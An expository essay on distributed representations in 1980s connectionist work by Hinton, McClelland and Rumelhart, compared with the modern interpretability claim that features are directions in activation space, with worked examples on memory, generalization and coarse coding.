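# Distributed representations in connectionism and the modern claim that features are directions

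## Units, patterns and directions: the background

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by weighted connections. When a network recognises a dog in a photograph, something in its internal activity must correspond to the dog, and researchers have described this in more than one way. In the 1980s, a group of psychologists and computer scientists in connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with such networks, argued for *distributed representations*. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the effort to work out what a trained network computes and how, have argued that networks represent *features*, meaning properties of the input, as directions in a space with one axis for each unit. Both accounts use the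 same few mathematical ideas.

### Units, weights and readouts

The computing element is a *unit*, which modern papers often call a "neuron". At any moment a unit has an activation, a single number. Depending on the model, the activation can be only 0 or 1, any value between two limits, or any real number. Each connection from one unit to another has a *weight*, which is positive if the first unit excites the second and negative if it inhibits the second. In the general framework that Rumelhart and McClelland describe in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), each unit computes an output from what its neighbours send and passes it on, without a central program directing the units.

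In most models the total input to a unit is a weighted sum of the activations that reach it:

net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton describe a small network that produces the smell of an object from its appearance. Four visual units hold the pattern for the object's appearance, which for a rose is (+1, −1, −1, +1). One of the smell units has incoming weights (+0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25). Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives 1, the value this unit should have for the smell of a rose. If one visual unit drops to 0, the sum falls to 0.75, which is weaker but still has the right sign.

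Most networks then pass the sum through a *nonlinearity*, a function whose graph is not a straight line. A threshold function gives 1 if the sum exceeds some value and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid is a smoothed threshold that levels off at a minimum and a maximum. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which is common in modern networks, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, extra layers add no computing power. Two steps that each multiply the activations by a table of weights W give the same result as one step that multiplies them by W². Rumelhart and McClelland point out that a purely linear network therefore gains nothing from hidden units, which lie between input and output.

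The *activation vector* of a group of units is the list of their activations in a fixed order. It is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so two units give a point on a plane, three a point in ordinary space, and ten thousand a point in a space of ten thousand dimensions. The vector changes with the input, while the weights change only when the network learns. In connectionist terms, the weights hold the network's knowledge and the activation vector is its current representation.

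A *linear readout* takes a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector and compares it with a threshold to give a yes or a no. It is the standard test of whether a group of units makes a piece of information available, because a single further unit can do the same computation. If a linear readout can detect that a picture contains a dog, the next unit can use that fact in one step.

### Local and distributed representation

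The simplest way to represent a set of things is to give each one its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, call this a *local representation* and grant that it is easy to understand and build, since the network's wiring mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. They define a *distributed representation* as one in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Both conditions are necessary. A network that used ten units for cats and another ten for dogs would meet the first condition, but it would still be local because each unit would represent only one kind of thing.

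A representation is also distributed only relative to a particular set of items. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, a set of undated teaching slides, Geoffrey Hinton defines a distributed representation as a many-to-many relationship between two types of representation, such as concepts and neurons. He argues that every neuron must represent something, and that the representation of that thing is local. He compares calling a representation distributed with calling an object "moving", which makes sense only relative to something else. A unit that is active for all furry things is both a local representation of furriness and part of a distributed representation of cats.

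The 1986 volumes do not fully settle how much meaning a single unit has to carry. Rumelhart and McClelland describe the units of a distributed scheme as standing for small, feature-like entities, which the group called microfeatures. McClelland and colleagues also allow that the units "may have no particular meaning as individuals", in which case inspecting them one at a time may reveal nothing.

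### A code with two units

Suppose that a network has two units with which to record the animals in a picture. Let the pattern for "cat" be (1, 1) and the pattern for "dog" be (1, −1). The first unit has the value 1 for either animal and so cannot tell them apart. The second has a different sign for each, and if every picture contained exactly one animal it would be enough by itself. But a picture may contain both animals, or neither. Let c be the strength with which a cat is present and d the strength with which a dog is, and let the network add the two patterns in those proportions:

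c × (1, 1) + d × (1, −1) = (c + d, c − d)

The first unit now gives the total amount of animal, and the second gives the difference between cat and dog. A zero on the second unit could mean an empty picture or a cat and a dog together, so identifying the animal requires both units. Half the sum of the units is c, and half their difference is d. Each of these is a linear readout, with weights (½, ½) for cat and (½, −½) for dog, and a threshold such as ½ converts it to a yes or no. This small representation is fully distributed because each animal uses both units and each unit helps represent both animals.

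A vector's *direction* is what stays the same when we multiply the vector by a positive number. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have the same direction but different lengths, so in this code the direction gives the kind of animal and the length gives how strongly it is present. To compare two directions, we take the inner product of the vectors by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For cat and dog this is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. In his chapter on linear algebra in Rumelhart and McClelland, Michael Jordan explains the inner product as a measure of similarity. It equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so for vectors of fixed length it is greatest when they point the same way and falls to zero when they are at 90 degrees. Vectors at 90 degrees are *orthogonal*. The same formula defines the angle between vectors with any number of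 entries.

Orthogonality keeps dogs from affecting the cat readout. The rose network shows the same effect with four units. Its visual pattern for a grilled steak, (−1, +1, −1, +1), is orthogonal to its pattern for the rose, so if we feed the steak pattern to the unit with the rose weights, the four products sum to zero.

If we keep the points for cat and dog where they are and turn the axes 45 degrees clockwise, one new axis runs through dog and the other through cat. Measured along these axes, dog is (√2, 0) and cat is (0, √2), where √2 is the length of the original vectors. Each animal now has its own number, so the code has become local. A set of axes like this is a *basis*, a set of vectors from which we can build every vector in the space in exactly one way by scaling and adding. Any space of two or more dimensions has infinitely many bases, and the same vector has different coordinates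 in each. Whether a code looks local or distributed therefore depends on the axes we use to read it.

Redrawing the axes does not change the units, and a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. A ReLU applied to the original pair of units leaves cat at (1, 1) but moves dog to (1, 0). The two patterns are then 45 degrees apart, so a readout for one also responds partly to the other. A ReLU applied along the turned axes would leave both patterns unchanged. The choice of axes therefore affects the result only when the processing is nonlinear.

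A space of n dimensions has room for at most n orthogonal directions. With two units, cat and dog already take up both. A third animal can't be orthogonal to both of them, and a rabbit at (1, 0) is orthogonal to neither, so a rabbit on its own produces ½ on the cat readout and ½ on the dog readout. Such errors are called *interference*. How much they matter depends largely on *sparsity*, which means that only a few of the possible items are present at any one time. A photograph, for example, shows very few of the things that it could show, and items that seldom occur together seldom interfere with each other. Connectionists and modern researchers both rely on sparsity. Hinton and colleagues state that the most economical of their codes works only when the features are relatively sparse, and the best-known modern experiments vary sparsity.

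### Two research communities

Hinton (1989) describes connectionist models as networks of many simple, neuron-like units that interact through weighted connections. The best-known statement of the programme came from the parallel distributed processing (PDP) group, which David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton started at the University of California, San Diego. They decided on a joint book in December 1981, and it appeared in two volumes in 1986, with contributors from psychology, physics, neuroscience and computer science. One forerunner of the group was the psychologist Karl Lashley, who insisted in 1950 that the brain has no cells reserved for particular memories.

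The group opposed the habit of giving each concept its own unit. It also opposed the belief that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, so that the right software would be enough to explain it. McClelland and colleagues thought the explanation also had to include the brain's architecture, with its many simultaneous interactions. They offered as evidence a network that learned English past tenses from examples. It came to add "-ed" to verbs that were not in its examples, and it made childlike errors such as "camed", although nobody had given it a rule and it had no mechanism for forming one. Hinton and colleagues, however, warn against seeing distributed representations as an alternative to symbolic schemes such as semantic networks. They prefer to describe these representations as a way of implementing such schemes in parallel hardware, with some unexpected properties.

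The interpretability researchers who now speak of features as directions study large trained networks to find out what is inside them, whereas the PDP group designed or trained small networks to explain human thought. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard University, describes the aim as reverse engineering. It argues that this requires splitting a network's representations into features that a person can study separately, because nobody can hold a whole network in mind at once. This would be easier if each unit corresponded to one feature, as some do in the image classifier InceptionV1, where certain units respond to curves, but in language models this seems to be rare. The paper therefore treats features as directions. An activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of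 its feature, just as the animal code adds c of cat to d of dog. The paper's standard illustration comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". The paper also argues that networks can hold more features than they have dimensions, which it calls superposition.

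Elhage and colleagues list distributed representations among the ideas closely related to theirs. In the two-unit code, a connectionist can correctly call (1, 1) a pattern over two units, and an interpretability researcher can correctly call it a feature direction. But the older definition relates items to units, while the newer one relates features to directions, whether or not those directions line up with the units. A network with one unit per concept therefore satisfies the newer definition, since each unit's axis is a direction, even though it uses the scheme that the PDP group wanted to replace. This leaves open whether the two definitions describe the same idea.

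## The PDP case for representing concepts as patterns

Local representation is easier to build and understand, but Hinton and colleagues in the PDP group favored representing concepts as patterns because of what a network can then do. It can recall a whole item from part of a description, extend what it learns about one thing to similar things, and learn a new concept without adding a unit.

Before making their case, Hinton and colleagues specified that patterns were meant to implement symbolic schemes, not to replace them. Higher-level theorists could then take certain operations for granted. For example, a psychologist can reasonably assume that people simply find the rule that best fits a situation if the underlying network does this automatically. Without such a mechanism, the assumption may seem like an appeal to magic. Hinton and colleagues also suspected that the higher-level theories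 were only roughly true. A network can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant, and theories stated in explicit rules do not easily capture this.

In a second disclaimer, Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed representations can be reconciled with the extensive neuropsychological evidence that different brain regions do different jobs, because each concept is spread over many cells within a region. Mental images and sentence structures would each have their own module, while two different images would be alternative patterns in the same module. The representations are therefore "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

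### Memory as inference

A conventional computer stores each item at an address and needs that address to retrieve it, whereas people can retrieve a memory from part of its content. Given the description "an actor, intelligent, a politician", many people quickly think of someone who fits, and they can often do so even when part of a description is wrong. Programmers can imitate this with hash coding, which computes an address from part of an item's content, but only if they know in advance which combinations of descriptors will serve as cues and the cues contain no errors. Otherwise the computer has to search for the best match, and it can't speed up the search by discarding every item that fails to fit one of the cues, because that cue may be wrong.

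In a distributed memory, all the items are patterns over the same units. A partial description turns on some of these units, which then excite or inhibit the others through the weights until the activity stops changing. The resulting pattern is the item the network recalls. To store a new item, the network adjusts its weights so that the item's pattern is stable. McClelland and colleagues stress that such a network keeps no copies of its patterns, only the connection strengths that allow it to re-create them. Each weight helps to store many patterns, so no memory has a separate location in the network.

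Hinton and colleagues suggest thinking of the weights as a very large set of plausible rules. Each active unit stands for one microfeature of the item, and each weight is a *microinference*, a rule of thumb that one microfeature is evidence for or against another. Any pattern of activity fits some of these rules and violates others. A pattern is stable if it violates them less than any neighbouring pattern does.

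Suppose eight units record what was on the table at breakfast: coffee, milk, toast, butter, eggs, bacon, porridge and honey. A unit has the value +1 if its item was there and −1 if it was not. Monday's breakfast lacked only porridge and honey, Tuesday's lacked only eggs and bacon, and Wednesday's lacked only toast and butter. A simple way to store all three breakfasts is to set the weight between two units to the number of days they agreed minus the number of days they differed. Toast and butter agreed every day, so the weight between them is +3. Coffee and toast agreed on two days and differed on one, which gives +1. Toast and eggs agreed only on Monday, which gives −1, so toast is weak evidence against eggs.

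Now let the cue be toast, butter, eggs and bacon, with the other four units at 0. The coffee and milk units each receive +1 from each of the four cue units, a total of +4, and turn on. The porridge and honey units each receive −4 and turn off. The network has now recalled Monday's breakfast, and it stops changing because the input to every unit agrees with that unit's current state.

We can measure how badly a pattern fits by adding up the sizes of the weights it violates, which are the positive weights between units that differ and the negative weights between units that agree. For Monday's breakfast the total is 8, and changing any single item raises it to 13, so this pattern is stable. A breakfast with all eight items is also stable, because its total is 12 and removing any one item raises it to 13 or more. Nobody ate this breakfast, and it is stable only because the same weights store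 traces of three real breakfasts.

Hinton and colleagues distinguish genuine memories from confabulations by their history. A genuine memory is a pattern that is stable because the weights changed when it occurred, whereas a confabulation is stable because of the weight changes that stored several other patterns. The same process produces both, and the person remembering may be unable to tell them apart. Psychologists such as Frederic Bartlett had long held that human memory works by plausible reconstruction. Hinton and colleagues thought this would surprise only people who picture memory as a filing cabinet, from which one takes out the same copy one put in.

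The imaginary breakfast also shows that a network can settle into a pattern that fits fairly well when a better one exists. A network that always finds the best fit is easier to imagine than to build. One approach uses units that turn on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their input. The mathematics of statistical mechanics then guarantees that the better an item fits the description, the more likely the network is to produce it.

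### How a fact about chimpanzees spreads

To store a new item without wiping out the items already in its weights, a network changes a very large number of weights very slightly. For the stored pattern, all the small changes help, and their effects add up. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and others hinder, so they mostly cancel. A similar pattern receives part of the effect. In the simplest case, we add a small multiple of one pattern to the weights leading into an output unit. The unit's response to any second pattern then changes by the same multiple of the inner product of the two patterns.

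If all the patterns were orthogonal, every such inner product would be zero and learning one item would never disturb another. Hinton and colleagues reject this option because it would also eliminate generalization. The spread of learning from one item to another is harmful interference when the task is to remember unrelated items exactly, but they argue that it is normally helpful because we constantly meet situations that are similar but not identical to earlier ones.

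Their example is a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it more likely that gorillas do. In a network, the new fact changes the weights leading out of the units that are active for chimpanzees. If the gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, those changes alter its effects as well, and the network needs no separate step to draw the conclusion. (The onions need a group of units of their own, so that the network can represent the animal and the food at once.)

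Suppose the person then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions. The estimate for gorillas should fall, because the taste now seems peculiar to chimpanzees. To produce this result, the network needs two subgroups of units, one with a subpattern that is identical for all apes and another with a subpattern that differs from ape to ape. Similarity between the overall patterns is not enough. When the network is first trained on the fact about chimpanzees and onions, it has no information about whether the fact applies to all apes or only to chimpanzees, so the training changes the weights from all the active units. Later facts about other apes then strengthen or weaken the effect of the shared subpattern.

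To illustrate the process with a small calculation, suppose an expectation of 1 means "likes onions" and 0 means "does not", and each expectation is the sum of a contribution from the shared ape subpattern and one from the animal's own subpattern. Assume that all subpatterns have the same number of active units, that the apes' own subpatterns do not overlap, and that every contribution starts at 0. Training corrects errors by changing the weights from all the active units equally, and repeats over the facts until all the expectations are correct.

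| What the network has learned | Contribution of the ape subpattern | Contribution of the chimpanzee subpattern | Expectation for gorillas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees like onions | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Chimpanzees do; gibbons and orangutans do not | ¼ | ¾ | ¼ |
| Chimpanzees, gibbons and orangutans all do | ¾ | ¼ | ¾ |

The first fact divides equally between "ape" and "chimpanzee", and gorillas inherit the ape half. In the second row, the gibbon and orangutan subpatterns each contribute −¼, which cancels the ¼ they inherit as apes. The estimate for gorillas has fallen to ¼ but is still above its starting value of 0, as Hinton and colleagues said it might be. Each further ape that dislikes onions lowers the estimate again. With eight such apes it is 1/10, and nearly all the knowledge about onions is specific to chimpanzees.

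Any subset of microfeatures can define a type, so nobody has to decide in advance which groupings will matter. One subset might be common to all apes and another, partly overlapping, to all pets, and an animal could belong to both types. More general types correspond to smaller subsets because their members have fewer microfeatures in common.

In a local network, which has one unit per concept, changing the weights on the chimpanzee unit does not change the gorilla unit. The usual remedy is to let activity spread from each concept's unit to the units for similar concepts, so that knowledge attached to them also has some effect. Hinton and colleagues concede that this makes local and distributed schemes hard to separate, since activating a concept in either one turns on many units. A local model that McClelland published in 1981 has a unit for each of 27 members of two imaginary gangs, the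 Jets and the Sharks, with links to units for properties such as age and occupation. Activating "Shark" and "in his 20s" retrieves Ken, the only man who fits. If the model lacks the information that Lance is a burglar, it fills this in from other people who resemble him. McClelland and colleagues present the model as a stepping stone to more distributed ones. But since a local model can recall from content and generalize, these abilities do not by themselves establish that a memory is distributed.

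### Concepts without spare units

A network that gives each concept its own unit must, at some definite moment, classify a concept as new and assign it an unused unit with suitable connections. Finding such a unit is hard if, as Hinton and colleagues assume, learning after early development only changes the strength of existing connections. They imagine a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others. A given unit then has a one in a hundred chance of being connected to any particular other unit, and a one in a trillion chance of being connected to six particular others. The chance that any of the million units has the right six connections is therefore only one in a million.

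Defenders of local representation had proposed linking concept units indirectly, through several layers of intermediate units. Such layers contain so many pathways that one almost certainly joins any two concepts. But each unit along that path must then serve only that link, which wastes all but one of its outgoing connections. Hinton and colleagues thought this was an inefficient way to use the brain.

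A network with distributed representations can learn a new concept just by changing its weights so that a new pattern becomes stable. It can make these changes over many occasions, so the concept can emerge gradually. It can also split a concept into two slightly different ones by altering some of the weights a little, whereas a local scheme would have to copy a unit and all its connections. The difficulty is in choosing the pattern, because a random one would have the wrong effects on the rest of the network, and correcting them would take large weight changes that would damage other knowledge. The best pattern is the one that requires the least change to the weights. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues call learning such patterns one of the theory's central problems.

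### Words, meanings and damage

The argument so far relies on similar things having similar patterns, so it looks weakest where similarity is no guide. Hinton and colleagues chose such a case, mapping the spelling of short words to their meanings, because it favours advocates of local schemes. Knowing what "cat" means does not help anyone guess the meaning of "cot". A local scheme handles this easily, because each word's unit can activate any meaning. In a distributed scheme, words with similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so it seems we could not change the meaning of one without disturbing the others.

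Their simulated network had three groups of units, each either on or off. Thirty grapheme units represented the written word. They were divided into three sets of ten, and a three-letter word turned on one unit in each set. Another 30 units, called sememe units, stood for elements of meaning. Each word's meaning was a random selection of these, with a probability of 0.2 for each unit, so a meaning had six on average. Spelling could influence meaning only through the third group, 20 word-set units. The network learned 20 words. Each word used many word-set units, and many words shared each unit. The sememe units also influenced one another, which could turn a nearly correct meaning into the exact pattern.

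After long training, the network produced the correct meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing a single word-set unit usually made several words slightly less reliable, whereas in a network with one unit per word it would have destroyed one word and left the other nineteen intact. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word. The thirty on-off sememe units have about a billion possible patterns, of which only 19 are the meanings of the other words, so random errors would almost never match one. The missing unit left the sememe units with imperfect input, and their influence on one another sometimes turned it into the meaning of the wrong word.

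Hinton and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by certain kinds of brain damage. A patient who sees the word PEACH may say "apricot", which is puzzling because the patient must apparently have recognised "peach" to make a mistake so close to it in meaning. If reading works like the network, the written word produces roughly the right input to the units for meaning, which then settle on a neighbouring meaning, and there is no definite point at which the system has or has not found the word. The comparison applies only to the mechanism, because the network's meanings were random. It had no categories such as fruit, and its meanings could be close to one another only by accident.

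The experimenters also added random noise to every connection of the word-set units, and accuracy fell from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. (The starting figure was below 99.9 because they made the network respond faster, which gave the sememe units less time to settle.) When they retrained the network, it improved much faster than it had from the same accuracy during its original training, because the damaged weights were still close to a set that performs almost perfectly.

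When the experimenters left a few words out of the retraining, the network's errors on those words also fell substantially. All the pairings were random, so the practised words carried no information about what the others meant. The others improved because every weight helps to encode every word, so practice on some words tends to remove the noise from all the weights. If each word had a separate unit, practice on one would do nothing for another. Hinton and colleagues therefore call the recovery of unpractised items a qualitative signature of distributed representations. In *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, an unsigned online re-implementation, half the weights were set to zero, and retraining on 18 of the 20 words then partly restored the other two.

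The signature is the simulation's most distinctive result because it separates the two schemes, which recall and generalization did not. The simulation is weaker evidence for economy, since its 20 word-set units would have been enough for a local scheme with one unit for each of the 20 words.

### Features that nobody assigned

In most earlier demonstrations of sensible generalization, the experimenter had chosen the patterns and given similar ones to similar concepts, so a critic could fairly object that the knowledge came from the experimenter. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) set out to show that a network could learn the patterns itself.

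The task used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees had the same structure, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, connected the people. The network received a person and a relationship and had to output everyone who had that relationship to the person. For Colin and "aunt", for example, the correct output was Jennifer and Margaret.

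The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. Hinton chose this local code because it makes all people equally similar and does not indicate which people belong together. The 24 person units fed a group of 6 units, and the 12 relationship units fed another group of 6. With so few units, the network could not give each person a separate unit, so it had to learn a pattern for each. Both groups fed a central layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of 6, which fed 24 output units, one per person.

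The network learned by back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, presented in the same year. The procedure starts from a measure of the total error,

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the actual activation of an output unit, d is the desired one, and the sum runs over all output units and all training examples. Working backwards from the output layer, it calculates how much a small change in each weight w would change E. It then moves every weight a short distance in the direction that reduces the error:

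Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here ε is a small number that sets the step size. The procedure doesn't specify what the units between input and output should represent, so they come to represent whatever reduces the error.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 combinations of a person and a relationship that had an answer. After 1,500 passes through the set, it had learned them all. He then looked at the weights from the 24 people to their group of 6 units. One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Most of the others did not depend on nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as their Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other. A second unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, although the training data did not label people by generation. Another encoded the branch of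 the family. These features are useful because they support microinferences, such as that if the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer must also be old.

None of the six units for people encoded a person's sex, because the network didn't need the first person's sex to find the answer. Each of the twelve relationships already fixes the sex of the answer, since an aunt is a woman whoever's aunt she is. One of the six units for relationships did nothing except predict the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that adding a relationship such as "spouse" would have pushed the network to encode the first person's sex too. The network's features thus reflected the questions it had to answer, not simply the facts we might consider most important about a person.

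Hinton proposed describing a unit that encodes "old" by listing the people for whom it is active, which avoids arguing over whether the network understands the word. Each unit divides the people into two sets, and a good representation is a collection of divisions that makes the regularities of the domain easy to express. He also made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2 per cent after every change, so that only those that kept reducing the error stayed large.

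He tested generalization on the four combinations he had left out of training. He trained the network twice, from different random starting weights, and it got all four right the first time and three the second. Simple correlation between inputs and outputs could not explain this, because it favored wrong answers. In training, the person in each test question had occurred with other answers but never with the correct one. Rumelhart and colleagues mention only the run with four correct answers.

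Eight test answers in all are enough to show that a network can find useful features, but they are weak evidence of how well it generalizes. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, later wrote that the network had trouble when more than four facts were missing from its training. They also noted as a weakness that the network had separate groups of units for the person in the question and the person in the answer, and nothing guaranteed that it would learn the same features for both.

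## How 1980s networks held more items than units

The word-meaning simulation did not settle whether distributed representations save units, but Hinton and colleagues argued by calculation that they do. They calculated how accurately a group of units can record something that varies continuously, such as a position, and how few units can link a vocabulary to its meanings. Hinton and David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a working memory on the same principle. Touretzky and Ronald Rosenfeld later calculated how much such memories can hold.

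### Accuracy from large, overlapping fields

Suppose that a network has to record the position of a dot on a square, using units that are either on or off. Hinton and colleagues define the accuracy of a code as the number of different patterns it produces as the dot moves a standard distance. (They rule out units with arbitrarily precise activations, because a single one could hold an infinite amount of information.)

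The local solution divides the square into small, non-overlapping zones and assigns one unit to each. With 10,000 units the zones form a 100 × 100 grid, so a dot that crosses the square from side to side produces 100 different patterns. Accuracy is proportional to the square root of the number of units, or to the kth root in a space of k dimensions. Complicated features therefore require very many units. A short edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so a million units would distinguish only ten values of each. Separate groups of units for horizontal and vertical position would take fewer units, but with two dots present, the pattern would not show which horizontal value went with which vertical one.

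The local code also wastes most of what its units could convey. If a unit is on with probability q, its state carries

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information, which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when q is ½. With one dot on the square, each of the 10,000 units is on one time in 10,000 and carries about 0.0015 bits. To use the units better, the network needs them to be on more often, so each must respond to a larger part of the square.

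*Coarse coding* achieves this with large, overlapping zones. The zone to which a unit responds is its *receptive field*. In the simplest version, the fields are circles of the same radius r with randomly scattered centres, and a dot turns on every unit whose field contains it. As the dot moves along a straight line, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a field. It crosses each field's edge twice, once entering and once leaving, so the number of different patterns is about twice the number of fields the line passes through. The number is slightly lower if the dot enters and leaves a field without crossing another edge in between, because the earlier pattern then returns, but this is rare if many fields cover every point.

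The line passes through a field if the field's centre lies within a distance r of the line. On the square, these centres occupy a strip of width 2r, so their number is proportional to r and to the total number of units n. In three dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder, and its cross-section is a circle with an area proportional to r². In k dimensions the cross-section has k − 1 dimensions and its size is proportional to r^(k−1). The length of the line is fixed, so the accuracy a follows the rule

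a ∝ n r^(k−1)

If the square has sides of length 1, the radius is 0.05 and there are still 10,000 units, the strip has an area of 0.1. Ignoring the edges of the square, it contains about 1,000 centres, so the dot produces about 2,000 patterns as it crosses, compared with 100 for the local grid. Each position turns on about 79 units instead of one.

Doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2^(k−1), which is 2 for the square and 32 for the six-dimensional edge. Although larger fields make each active unit less specific, they make the combination of active units much more specific, because the dot must lie where all their fields overlap.

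In his teaching slides, Hinton explains the result by the amount of boundary. Each unit draws a boundary between the points that turn it on and the points that do not. Dividing a space into many small regions takes a lot of boundary, and a large field has more of it than a small one. His example replaces a grid of small cells with three overlapping grids of cells three times as wide. If there are 30 × 30 small cells, the local code needs 900 units. Each coarse grid needs only 10 × 10, apart from a few extra cells at the edges. The three coarse grids are shifted by one small cell relative to one another, so together they identify every small cell with about 300 units. On a line, the same method would replace 30 small cells with three sets of 10 and save no units. This matches the formula, since r^(k−1) is always 1 when k is 1.

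Hinton and colleagues suggest that this may change how we interpret the visual cortex, where units that respond to complex features often have large receptive fields. These large fields may serve to pinpoint where a feature is, whereas researchers usually take them as a first step towards recognising an object wherever it appears. In his slides, Hinton adds that the brain would need such accuracy to judge whether the parts of an object are in the right positions relative to each other.

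### Sparse features with similar effects

The derivation considers each dot on its own. When many dots crowd together, each field contains several of them, and many different arrangements of dots produce the same pattern. Coarse coding therefore works only when the features present are relatively sparse. Hinton and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the diameter of the fields should be of the same order as the spacing between features present together.

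They describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and resolution. Accuracy depends on how far a dot must move before the pattern changes, and resolution depends on how close two dots can be before the pattern no longer distinguishes them. In the example with 10,000 units, the pattern changes about every 1/2,000 of the square's width, but by the rule of thumb two dots should be about 1/10 of the width apart. The network can handle a few dots that are close together if its units count the dots in their fields instead of just turning on.

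Coarse coding needs sparse features because it uses units more efficiently by turning each one on more often. If the features are so dense that the units of a local code would already be on about half the time, coarse coding can only make things worse.

Coarse coding has a second limit because a representation has to affect other parts of the network. Suppose the effect of a pattern is the sum of the effects of its active units. Two dots that are close together turn on nearly the same units, so they must have nearly the same effects. Hinton and colleagues conclude that coarse coding is useful only if the effect a feature should have is roughly the average of the effects its neighbours should have. They think this is nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, and the scale at which it stops being true sets an upper limit on the size of the receptive fields. A network could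 avoid the limit by first converting the pattern into activity in finely tuned units, but then it would need all the units that coarse coding was supposed to save.

They also noticed that coarse-coded representations tend to become coarser when they interact with each other. They thought units within each representation probably had to inhibit one another to prevent this, but left the question for further research.

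### Words that share units

Words have no positions in a space, but a set of words can take the place of a receptive field. One unit might respond to all four-letter words that begin with HE, and another to all words with at least two Ts. Together, the active units identify the one word that belongs to all their sets. Hinton and colleagues used this idea to calculate whether a network could represent a vocabulary with fewer units than words, even though words with similar spellings have unrelated meanings, which breaks the rule about similar effects.

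The calculation uses the same three layers as the trained simulation, but with no learning and no connections among the sememe units, which stand for elements of meaning. A word turns on every word-set unit whose set contains it. Each of these units sends positive input to every sememe in the meaning of any word in its set. For example, a word-set unit for "cat" and 199 other words sends positive input to the sememes of all 200 words.

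The threshold of the sememe units is adjusted to stay just below the number of active word-set units, so a sememe turns on only if every active word-set unit supports it. If the word is "cat", then "cat" belongs to all the active sets, and all its sememes turn on. The only possible error is turning on a sememe that is not part of the meaning of "cat" but happens to receive support from every active unit.

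To find how often this happens, let p be the proportion of words whose meaning contains the sememe, w the number of words in each set, and u the number of word-set units that a word turns on. One of the w words in an active set is "cat", which lacks the sememe. The set gives the sememe no support if the other w − 1 words lack it too, and the probability of this is (1 − p)^(w−1). The set therefore supports the sememe with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1). All u sets must do so for the sememe to turn on, which gives the probability of a false sememe:

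f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

If each set contains only one word, the code is local and f is 0.

If each word turns on 100 units and each set contains 200 words, a network with 5,000 word-set units can represent 10,000 words, because 10,000 × 100 and 5,000 × 200 both give one million word-unit pairings. In general, the number of words per unit is w/u, which here is 2. If a sememe occurs in one word in a hundred, then p is 0.01, and each active set supports a given false sememe with probability 1 − (0.99)¹⁹⁹, or about 0.865. The sememe needs the support of all 100 sets, which has a probability of 0.865¹⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10 million. If there were 1,000 sememes in all, about one word in 2,000 would acquire a false one.

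The scheme fails if a sememe occurs in one word in ten (p = 0.1), because a set of 200 words then contains about 20 with the sememe, so almost every set supports it and an error is practically certain. The table, from the chapter by Hinton and colleagues in Rumelhart and McClelland, shows how f changes with set size when each word turns on 100 units.

| Words in each set (w) | Words per word-set unit (w/u) | f when p = 0.01 | f when p = 0.1 |
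|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.99 |
| 200 | 2 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| 800 | 8 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

Even with sparse sememes, the error rate rises from negligible to about one in six when the number of words per unit goes from two to four. Using more active units for each word doesn't always help, because the sets must also grow to keep the number of words per unit fixed. With only 10 active units per word and 40 words in each set, there are still four words per unit, but f falls to about 13 in a million. Hinton and colleagues conclude that, in general, word-set units can be quite unspecific as long as the sememe units are fairly specific.

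With the strict threshold, a missing connection may keep a correct sememe off because the sememe needs support from every active unit. Lowering the threshold allows for missing connections but lets in more false sememes, which additional word-set units can remove. Alternatively, each word-set unit can turn off the sememes that do not occur in any of its words. A missing inhibitory connection then does little harm if other units turn off the same sememe.

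Hinton and colleagues argue that their formula underestimates what a real network could do because it leaves out connections among the sememes and the adjustment of weights that cause the most frequent errors. Their trained simulation had both.

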